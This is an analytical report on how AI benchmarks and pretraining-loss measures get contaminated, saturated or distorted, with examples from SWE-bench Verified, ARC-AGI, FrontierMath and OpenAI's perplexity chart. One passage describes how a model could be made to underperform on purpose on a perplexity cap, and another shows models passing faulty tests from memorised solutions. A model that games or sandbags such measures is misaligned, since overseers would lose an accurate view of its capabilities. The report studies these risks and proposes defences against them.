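A developer can also build training tasks modelled on the test, as Surge AI openly did when it based office tasks on Toolathlon. Searching the training data for copied test items would find nothing, because none have to leak. Keeping the questions secret does little to prevent this if a few public examples show what they are like.

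Choosing between models by their test scores has a similar effect. Suppose a developer has 50 versions of a model, each of which would solve 70% of an endless supply of similar tasks. On a test of 120 tasks, each version's score has a standard error of 4.2 points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 50 would score about 79% on average, even though it is no better than the others. Real versions share many of their mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller, but it can occur even if the developer sees only the scores and never the questions.

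Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model trained on or how many versions its developer tried. When a score rises, they can't tell how much of the gain came from test material in the training data, how much came from picking the version that scored best, or whether the model got better.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding tasks, each from an issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. It writes a change without seeing the tests, and succeeds if the changed code passes all of them. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 from 1,699 in the original SWE-bench, after three engineers reviewed each one to filter out vague descriptions and unfair tests.

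SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of model announcements, but the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%.

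The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests required one particular way of writing the fix. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests check for things that the description leaves out. For example, one task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

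About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. If all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could get without it would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. Some are probably just very difficult, so the true maximum may be higher.

A model can pass a faulty task if it has memorised the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1.

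OpenAI then used GPT-5 to try to extract details of each task from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with up to 15 turns per attempt. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Opus 4.5, for example, quoted word for word a code comment that one fix had removed. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

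The faulty tests increased the advantage a model gets from contamination. A test that accepts only the official solution fails a model that solves the problem another way and passes one that has memorised the answer. Gains near the top of the scale could therefore come largely from memorisation. But OpenAI does not estimate how many points any model gained from exposure, so the audit is not evidence that the earlier gains were unreal.

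### Public, semi-private and private puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation tries to limit leaks by controlling who sees each task. Its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), consist of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

*ARC Prize 2025* describes ARC-AGI-2 as having public tasks that anyone may train on, 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models. These models run on their developers' computers, so each test sends the questions to the developer, with some risk of a leak. The foundation uses the private tasks to score an annual competition whose entries run without internet access. This protects the private tasks better but means the strongest commercial models are never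 tested on them.

A split like this also allows a rough check for overfitting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results for o3 on 400 public tasks and 100 semi-private ones. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training tasks. The rules allowed this, but ARC Prize had no version of o3 without this training to test, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much it had helped.

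Keeping test questions private does not stop developers from training models on similar ones. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles, millions if necessary, then solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The Foundation believes that something like this happened with both puzzle benchmarks, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its main evidence is Gemini 3's knowledge of the colour code, described earlier. That knowledge does not show how much familiarity with the format raised the score.

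Training on synthetic puzzles is not always enough for a system to solve unseen tasks. The winners of the 2025 competition combined it with further training at test time and solved only 24% of the private tasks.

### What ARC-AGI-3 changed

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles of earlier versions with small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid. Players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private, whereas in ARC-AGI-2 public tasks outnumbered private ones by about ten to one.

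The private games are also deliberately out of distribution. They are harder than the public games and mostly use different mechanics, so the public games serve only as a demonstration. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves, to show how little a public score means.

The score depends on how efficiently the player acts. If a fairly good human needs $h$ actions to complete a level on a first attempt and the model needs $a$, the model's score for that level is

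$$\min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total, so completing only the first level of every game at human speed would earn 6.7%. At launch, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

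Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a score of 62.7% on the semi-private games. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) adds the 99.9% score achieved with a provider adapter, which is software specific to the model's provider. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the December results.

| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
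| ARC-AGI-2, private | Competition winner, 2025 | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2, private | Competition winner, 2026 | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider adapter | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 competition | Winner, 2026 | 72.56% |

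The 37-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and manages its memory. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect with GPT-5.6. One setting retained the model's earlier reasoning, and the other compacted its history when it grew too long. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings. Some of the low early scores may therefore reflect poor memory between turns more than an inability to learn new games.

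The foundation keeps specialised harnesses off the official leaderboard because, it says, they help on games their designers have seen and not on others. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as clear evidence that the gains do not transfer to unseen games. But neither game was among the three the researchers worked from, so the example looks more like uneven transfer than no transfer.

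### Saturation in sixty benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks, using the scores of the top five models on each. If $s_1$ is the best score, $s_5$ the fifth-best and SE the standard error of their difference, the saturation index is

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right).$$

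The saturation index is 1 when the five models are tied and close to 0 when the gap between them is much larger than the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how SE treats the size of the test. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, and the top and fifth models score 90% and 88%. The index is 0.82 with the square root, which counts as high saturation, but practically zero with the full number. Switching to the full number left the ranking of the 60 benchmarks much the same, but only 18% of them kept their saturation category, out of five possible categories.

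The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Five models that all score 10% would give an index of 1, even though the benchmark is far from solved. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and call such a case stagnation, but the formula does not distinguish it from saturation near the ceiling.

The study's most surprising finding is that benchmarks with hidden tests were about as saturated as public ones. It concludes that secrecy alone is not a long-term defence. This is plausible, since developers can practise on similar tasks and choose models by score without seeing a hidden question. But the sample had 56 public benchmarks and only four with hidden tests. If two of the four were saturated, for instance, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 7% to 93%. The study gives little reason to believe that secrecy helps, but it can't rule out a large benefit.

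The evidence that benchmarks become more saturated with age is also modest. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend in the index was not statistically significant. In a regression on all the benchmark properties together, age and test size had the most consistent effects. Part of the size effect is automatic, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap in scores.

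Expert-written benchmarks such as ARC-AGI seemed to last longer than others of similar age, but ARC-AGI has not held up well since. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that a cheap open model scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks, at two cents per task, and 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2's, at four cents.

### Practice on similar tasks, or real progress

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems in several tiers of difficulty. When its hardest tier, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

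A score close to 100% on Tier 4 could mean that the problems leaked, that developers trained on thousands of problems of the same kind and so made Tier 4 an in-distribution test, or that the models became much better at mathematics in general. Saturation alone is not evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

Evidence from outside the benchmark is more helpful. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem, so the model had no existing proof to memorise. Results like this make it unlikely that leaks explain most of the rise in FrontierMath scores, and real progress probably accounts for a good part of it. They do not show what GPT-6 Astra would have scored without practice on similar problems, or how often models solve open problems, because developers choose which successes to announce.

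Practice on similar tasks is a more serious possibility for the ARC puzzles, because the public and private puzzles are alike, computers can check the answers, and models can easily generate new puzzles. The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 is somewhat better evidence of general skill because its private games use different mechanics from the public ones. But all the games share a grid, a small set of actions and a hidden goal, and developers had months after the launch to build games in that format.

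The competition entries are more open to inspection than commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the competition's public leaderboards. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agent tries short sequences of actions and records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files for later use. None of its weights were trained on the test games. This rules out one form of leak but not practice on similar tasks, because one selected entry in each track used weights trained by reinforcement learning on recorded attempts.

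A stronger test would compare two similar models, one trained on thousands of ARC-like games and one whose developer had excluded them from training. If the second model scored nearly as well as the first, training on such games would explain little of the rise in scores. Only a developer could run this comparison on a leading commercial model.

### Faulty tasks in a closed test

OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified because it could read the tasks and tests. If the same 500 tasks had been secret, outsiders would have seen scores level off near 80% and might have concluded that progress in coding had stalled. A later jump to 95% would have looked like a breakthrough, although it could have come from leaked official solutions.

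Careful checking by the builder reduces this risk but does not remove it. The original review of the 1,699 SWE-bench tasks took about 5,100 individual assessments, and at least 82 faulty tasks still got through.

Games are easier to check because a person completing a game proves that it can be solved. For ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game passed this test, not that a typical person can solve them all. Research mathematics has no equally easy check because very few people can attempt the problems.

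Results for individual tasks could also help outsiders find faults. If every strong model fails the same three games, those games are worth checking. But Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, a page that collects results on the benchmark, notes that the foundation publishes results by game only for the 25 public games. For the other 110, it publishes only overall scores.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What stays secret | Main cost | What outsiders can check | How long it is likely to last |
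|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden set | All test questions | Writing, checking and guarding the questions | Overall scores and a few sample tasks | Until training covers similar tasks |
| Regularly renewed set | The newest questions | A steady supply of new tasks of known difficulty | Old questions, once they retire | Months per edition, longer for the series |
| Generator with secret settings | The settings that produce the test | A program with enough variety | The program, and the settings after the test | Until training covers the program's range |
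| Third-party custody | Questions, and perhaps training data | Independent staff, secure computers and legal agreements | The custodian's methods and conclusions | As long as the underlying test |
| Disclosed training exclusions | Nothing, in principle | Filtering and keeping records | The developer's statement | As long as developers comply |

Replacing old tasks with new ones is the most direct answer to both leaks and practice, but it gets more expensive as models improve. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, based on how long the task takes a human. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says its recently expanded task set is already nearly saturated.

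A later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that time horizons had been doubling about every four months. At that rate, models would be able to do tasks eight times as long as they can manage now in about a year. Timing humans on those tasks would also take eight times as many hours per attempt. Models cannot yet design the evaluations themselves. When METR had them propose new ones, its staff judged none of the proposals useful.

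A program that generates test questions can produce new ones with almost no effort. The benchmark's maintainers can publish the program and keep the test's seeds and settings secret. But if those settings come from the same range that model developers can sample, the test is in-distribution for any model trained on the generator's output. The secret part therefore has to include something that changes the task, such as a rule that the public version lacks, and someone has to write that rule and check that it works.

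A custodian independent of the developers can keep questions away from them, limit how often they get a score, and inspect material that they will not publish. But what the custodian learns may remain secret. METR received unusually wide access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A similar agreement could cover training data. The public would then have an outsider's word that a test was unseen, which is better than the developer's word alone, but readers still couldn't check it.

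The easiest safeguard is for model developers to exclude the benchmark from training and disclose that they did. Benchmark creators can help by putting a canary string, a unique marker, in every file so that developers can find and remove the files before training. OpenAI recommends this, along with password protection for public copies. The marker is lost if someone copies a question by hand, and it doesn't help developers find similar tasks. A useful disclosure would also state whether the developer trained on tasks modelled on the benchmark, how many, and how often it used the benchmark to choose between versions of its model.

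These measures work better together. A custodian could hold several sets of matched difficulty, use one at a time and publish each after retiring it. To prove that nobody had altered a set, the custodian could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it in advance. The fingerprint would not reveal the questions, but it would no longer match the set if any of them changed. Auditors could then check the retired set for impossible tasks and wrong reference answers, and the custodian could recalculate the old scores without the faulty tasks.

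## How the choice of test text changes the measured progress of pretraining

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that a language model's loss on unseen text has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published the losses of successive models. But loss is measured on a particular text, and another text could have given a different rate of progress.

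### From four tokens to a scaling law

To explain log-perplexity, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model, seeing only the words before each token, gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

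$$\frac{3.00 + 1.61 + 0.69 + 2.30}{4} = 1.90.$$

The perplexity is $e^{1.90} \approx 6.7$, so the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 6.7 equally likely tokens.

To fit a scaling law, a researcher trains models with increasing amounts of compute $C$, measures their losses on the same held-out text, and fits a curve such as

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-b}.$$

$E$ is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Suppose models trained with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of compute have losses of 3.0, 2.2 and 1.8. The curve with $E = 1.4$, $k = 1.6$ and $b = 0.15$ fits all three, because each hundredfold increase in compute halves the gap between the loss and the floor. It predicts a loss of 1.6 at a million units.

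The successive gains are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. If compute grows by a steady percentage and nothing else changes, loss should therefore fall more slowly each year. All three constants depend on the test text. A file of standard legal notices, for example, would have a low floor.

### The curves from OpenAI and Anthropic

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of its base models on a fixed set of code from the company's own codebase. The post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), argues that developers should adopt perplexity as a common metric and use it to inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for later models. It also reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and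 that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

METR then fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models, with a bend where they meet in February 2026 (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR's ratio ranges from about 4 to 10 with other ways of fitting the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

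The earlier rate averages two very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023). That took at most 15 months, so the rate was at least 0.06 a year. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The decline in 2026 is very fast compared with that second period, but at most about two and a half times as fast as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

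OpenAI released GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, in February 2025, and its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5. A chart of the lowest loss reached so far would therefore drop in early 2025 and bend less sharply in 2026.

Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan supports shared measures of progress but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on development on loss. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test text, so the curves do not show whose models predict better.

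### Is a company's own code out of distribution?

OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* call the company's internal codebase their best held-out set, and one says "we joke that a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code. Because this code is private, it is unlikely to appear in text collected from the web.

OpenAI's code is held out, but it is not necessarily very different from the training data. Language models train on huge amounts of public code, much of which uses the same programming languages and libraries. OpenAI's code has its own function names and house style, so it tests code prediction under some distribution shift, but it is a poor test of how well a model predicts unfamiliar kinds of text.

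The size of the shift can also differ between models, even on the same files. If a file uses a library that first appeared in 2025, GPT-4 cannot have trained on that library, but GPT-6.2 may have trained on thousands of examples of its use. If a language model wrote some of the files, later models trained on similar output may predict those files better.

The software that prepares the text can also affect measured progress. The coding company Magic evaluated models on its own code and on private codebases it had acquired. According to its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, Magic used a different parser (the program that extracts text from documents) for its test sets than for its training data. A model can learn the quirks of its training parser, which would lower its loss on any text with the same quirks.

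Code is also unusually hard to check for contamination. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of test text from many sources, removed any training document that shared a paragraph of at least 13 tokens with the test data. It exempted code from this rule because code consists mostly of short lines that recur in unrelated programs.

### Why the curve bent

One explanation is that OpenAI did little to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company applied two years of accumulated research to its 2026 models, along with compute it had not yet used for pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training,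 and it expected later models to use more. If this explanation is right, the rapid fall should slow down once OpenAI has caught up.

Better training methods could also lower the loss without more compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of training recipes and datasets published between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as compute-efficient, and better models 3.7 times. They caution that data quality may matter less for large models.

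Patel and Han scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because they consider it obviously wrong to compare models trained on different data by their loss on a fixed text. OpenAI's chart makes this kind of comparison. The losses still measure how well each model predicts OpenAI's code, but a lower loss could come from training data that happens to suit that code.

Newer models may have trained on more code, an objection raised by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against it. Ivanov tested openly available models on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models that did well on one of these generally did well on the others. However, the models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, so differences in size could produce most of the correlation. OpenAI could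 still have moved its training mix towards code in 2026.

The age of the test files might matter too. If most of them date from 2025, and GPT-5.3 was the first model with training data from that year, the files would be more like its training data than that of earlier models, and loss would drop. But this would explain a single drop better than a continuing decline from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2 and then to OpenAI's next internal model.

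Changing the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, can also change the loss. In the chocolate example, the whole sentence has a probability of $0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.0005$, so its total loss is 7.60. Suppose a second model gives the sentence the same probability, but its tokeniser treats "really like" as one token. The sentence is 23 bytes long, including spaces.

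| Tokeniser | Tokens | Loss per token | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per word | 4 | 1.90 | 0.33 |
| "really like" as one token | 3 | 2.53 | 0.33 |

The second model looks worse per token, although the two predict the sentence equally well.

OpenAI used the cl100k tokeniser for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this change. The newer tokeniser has about twice the vocabulary, so it tends to divide text into fewer, longer tokens. If it produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, predictions as good as GPT-4's would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected chart would understate progress after GPT-4 and exaggerate the later acceleration. The lack of correction would not explain why loss fell in 2026 unless OpenAI then changed to a tokeniser with shorter tokens.

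OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. If the losses on individual tokens were independent and had a standard deviation of 2, the standard error would be 0.02 with 10,000 tokens and 0.002 with a million. In real code the losses are not independent, so these figures are too low. But at METR's fitted rate, loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November 2026, and testing all the models on the same tokens cancels much of the error when comparing them. Random noise is therefore unlikely to explain the bend.

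Repeated use of a small test set is a more serious problem. If engineers have spent years choosing training methods by their loss on this code, some of the improvement may be specific to that code, much as picking the best of 50 models by benchmark score inflates the chosen model's score.

The catching-up explanation seems the most plausible because it fits both the long stall and the timing of the bend. More code in the training mix could still explain a good part of the fall, but the published data aren't enough to show how much.

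| Possible cause | Data that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| More compute | The training compute of each model, for a chart of loss against compute |
| Better training methods | Losses of old and new methods with the same compute and data |
| More code in training | The share of code in each training mix, and each model's loss on other kinds of text |
| Test code that resembles newer training data | Losses on private code from different years, with human-written and AI-written files separated |
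| Different tokenisers | Loss per byte |
| A small or overused test set | The number of tokens, and losses on a second private codebase that engineers never used to choose methods |

Raschka also asks for a chart of loss against compute. The chart would need to show pretraining compute separately, because Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had been scaling up post-training much faster than pretraining.

### Better models at the same loss

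Base-model loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. According to Lorica, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The scores seem to come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks.

Ivanov estimated how quickly models improve without any change in loss. The sample contained 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted the formula

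$$\text{ECI} = a + bL + ct,$$

where $L$ is the base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for differences between tokenisers, and $t$ is the release date of the finished model. The coefficient $c$ was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over all, so progress at fixed perplexity was $6.9/13.3 = 52\%$ as fast, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

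Ivanov acknowledges that the estimate may not apply to the leading closed models. It also excludes models without reasoning training, so it omits jumps like the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. Makers of open-weight models may also benefit from training on the output of stronger closed models, which the leading developers can't do to the same extent.

The estimate implies that Pachocki's proposed cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because developers would have a reason to move more effort into reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic points out this incentive and adds that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. Developers could also look for better pretraining methods while the cap was in place, and their models could then improve very quickly if it were lifted.

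In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list four difficulties that Pachocki names with the proposal: laboratories are hard to compare, perplexity isn't linked to evaluations that call for specific action, progress also happens outside pretraining, and it isn't known how low loss can go. They think a third party could solve the first problem by building a test set for all companies.

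Larsen and colleagues also worry that a company could make its model's loss artificially high. A capable model that never writes the letter Z gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that, but a subtler version might work. Suppose a model gives a probability of one in a billion to the correct tokens in 1% of the test. Its loss on each is 20.7, which adds about 0.2 to the average. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then score about 0.97, close to GPT-3.5. They still favour the proposal, though they consider it weaker than some alternatives and would add limits on progress in training methods.

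The bend is also missing from broader measures of capability. According to Techkoll, neither ECI nor METR's own index accelerated when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. OpenAI's models could have improved mainly in this way while loss stalled, and then mainly through pretraining, with steady progress on benchmarks throughout. That steady progress would also be unsurprising if part of the fall in loss were specific to code.

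### Do losses on different texts fall together?

Early evidence suggested that the choice of test text made little difference to the shape of the loss curve. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) trained models on web pages and also tested them on text from other sources, including books and Wikipedia. Loss was higher on these sources but fell roughly in parallel with loss on held-out web pages.

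Those models all had similar training data. In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues compared models that differed in data, size and architecture. For two texts $x$ and $y$, such studies fit a relation of the form

$$L_y - E_y = K(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa},$$

where $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the floors, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are constants. Models trained on the same data fell on nearly the same curve, even when their sizes or architectures differed. Changing the training data moved them to a different curve.

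This can test the objection about code in OpenAI's training mix. Suppose that before 2026, each fall of 0.05 in loss on code went with a fall of about 0.10 on web text. If loss on code then fell by 0.12, a general improvement should lower loss on web text by about 0.24. A fall of only 0.08 would suggest that the training data had changed in a way that favoured code. OpenAI could check this by running its 13 base models on a few more texts.

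Paloma has text from 546 domains, drawn from 16 sources, including posts from 100 Reddit communities and code in 100 programming languages. Magnusson and colleagues also trained six models of a billion parameters each on about 150 billion tokens. The models were trained on different collections of text but with the same tokeniser and training settings, so differences in their losses should come from the data.

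More training or more parameters improved performance on nearly all domains. But when the training data came only from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, performance on some domains did not improve consistently during training. An average over all the text could hide this.

Much of that average also comes from a small number of very common tokens. In code, these might include brackets and indentation, so a model could improve its average a lot by predicting them better, without getting better at the rarer tokens that determine whether a program works.

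Even two texts on the same subject can give very different results. One model had a perplexity of 14 on a collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another collection that overlaps with it. On the second collection, the model did far worse than if it had given every token in its vocabulary the same probability, which would yield a perplexity of roughly 50,000. Magnusson and colleagues point out that such differences can come from how the collectors processed the text, which makes perplexity on academic papers an unreliable measure of academic knowledge.

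### The best model size depends on the test text

Developers also use loss to decide how large a model to train. With a fixed amount of compute, a model with more parameters has to train on fewer tokens. A common scaling law for $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Training takes roughly $C = 6ND$ operations. Minimising the loss for a given $C$ gives the best number of parameters:

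$$N^* = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)} \left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

$A$ and $B$ depend on the validation text, and so does the best model size, $N^*$. Suppose $\alpha = \beta = 1/3$, with $A = 2$ and $B = 1$ for text full of facts, and $A = 1$ and $B = 2$ for code. For an equal mixture of the two, $A = B = 1.5$, which gives $N^* = \sqrt{C/6}$. If the mixture is three-quarters facts, then $A = 1.75$ and $B = 1.25$, and with the same compute and training data the developer would choose a model $1.4^{1.5} \approx 1.66$ times as large.

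In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025), Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues found a similar effect. The compute-optimal model for knowledge questions had more parameters, while the one for code was trained on more data. The difference remained after they allowed for how much relevant text was in the training mix. A poorly chosen validation set could change the best number of parameters by nearly 50%. A developer who measured only loss on its own code might therefore build a model too small for the factual questions its users ask.

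Another option is to fit scaling laws directly to benchmark results. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. With this method, a developer can forecast performance without a validation text, but has to decide which benchmarks represent the work the model will do.

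## How the choice of test tasks changes scaling results for reinforcement learning

Researchers can compare any two language models by how well they predict the same text, which is the pretraining task, and most of what people ask of these models involves text. Reinforcement learning has no such common test. A policy trained to steer a robot arm can't attempt a maze, because it can't receive the maze's observations or choose its moves. Even when two policies can attempt the same tasks, the rewards may be in arbitrary units, and there is no natural collection of "all tasks" to sample from.

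Language-model agents avoid part of this problem, since they can attempt almost any task that someone can describe in text. But a researcher still has to choose the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts. Success rates also carry less information than loss when tasks are very hard, because a model that fails every task scores 0% whether or not it came close.

### Compute for a required level of skill

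In the online post *Proposal*, Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner suggested scaling laws that include the complexity of the problem. They wrote it after DeepMind's XLand results had led people to compare XLand agents with GPT-3. They doubted that a compute scaling curve from XLand would apply to harder problems. They compared this to training and testing GPT-3 only on very simple English, which would produce a scaling curve that might not hold for models of ordinary English.

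One proposal is to train agents with a single algorithm in generated environments while varying problem complexity, model size, compute and the number of training samples. The main result would be the compute needed to reach a fixed level of generalisation at each level of complexity. Fixing the level avoids plotting scores directly, since their somewhat arbitrary scale could give the scaling curves complicated shapes that mean little.

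The required level is a threshold that the agent's normalised score has to exceed on almost all tasks, so a high average can't make up for failures. For complexity $k$ and $M$ test tasks, one way to write the compute needed is

$$C^*(k) = \min\left\{C : \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[s_m(C,k) > \tau] \ge 1-\delta\right\},$$

where $s_m(C,k)$ is the score on task $m$ after training with compute $C$, $\tau$ is the threshold and $\delta$ is the share of tasks the agent may fail. Suppose agents need 10 GPU-days to reach the threshold in small worlds, 30 in worlds twice as large and 90 in worlds four times as large. Compute then triples with each doubling in size, so it grows roughly as size to the power 1.6.

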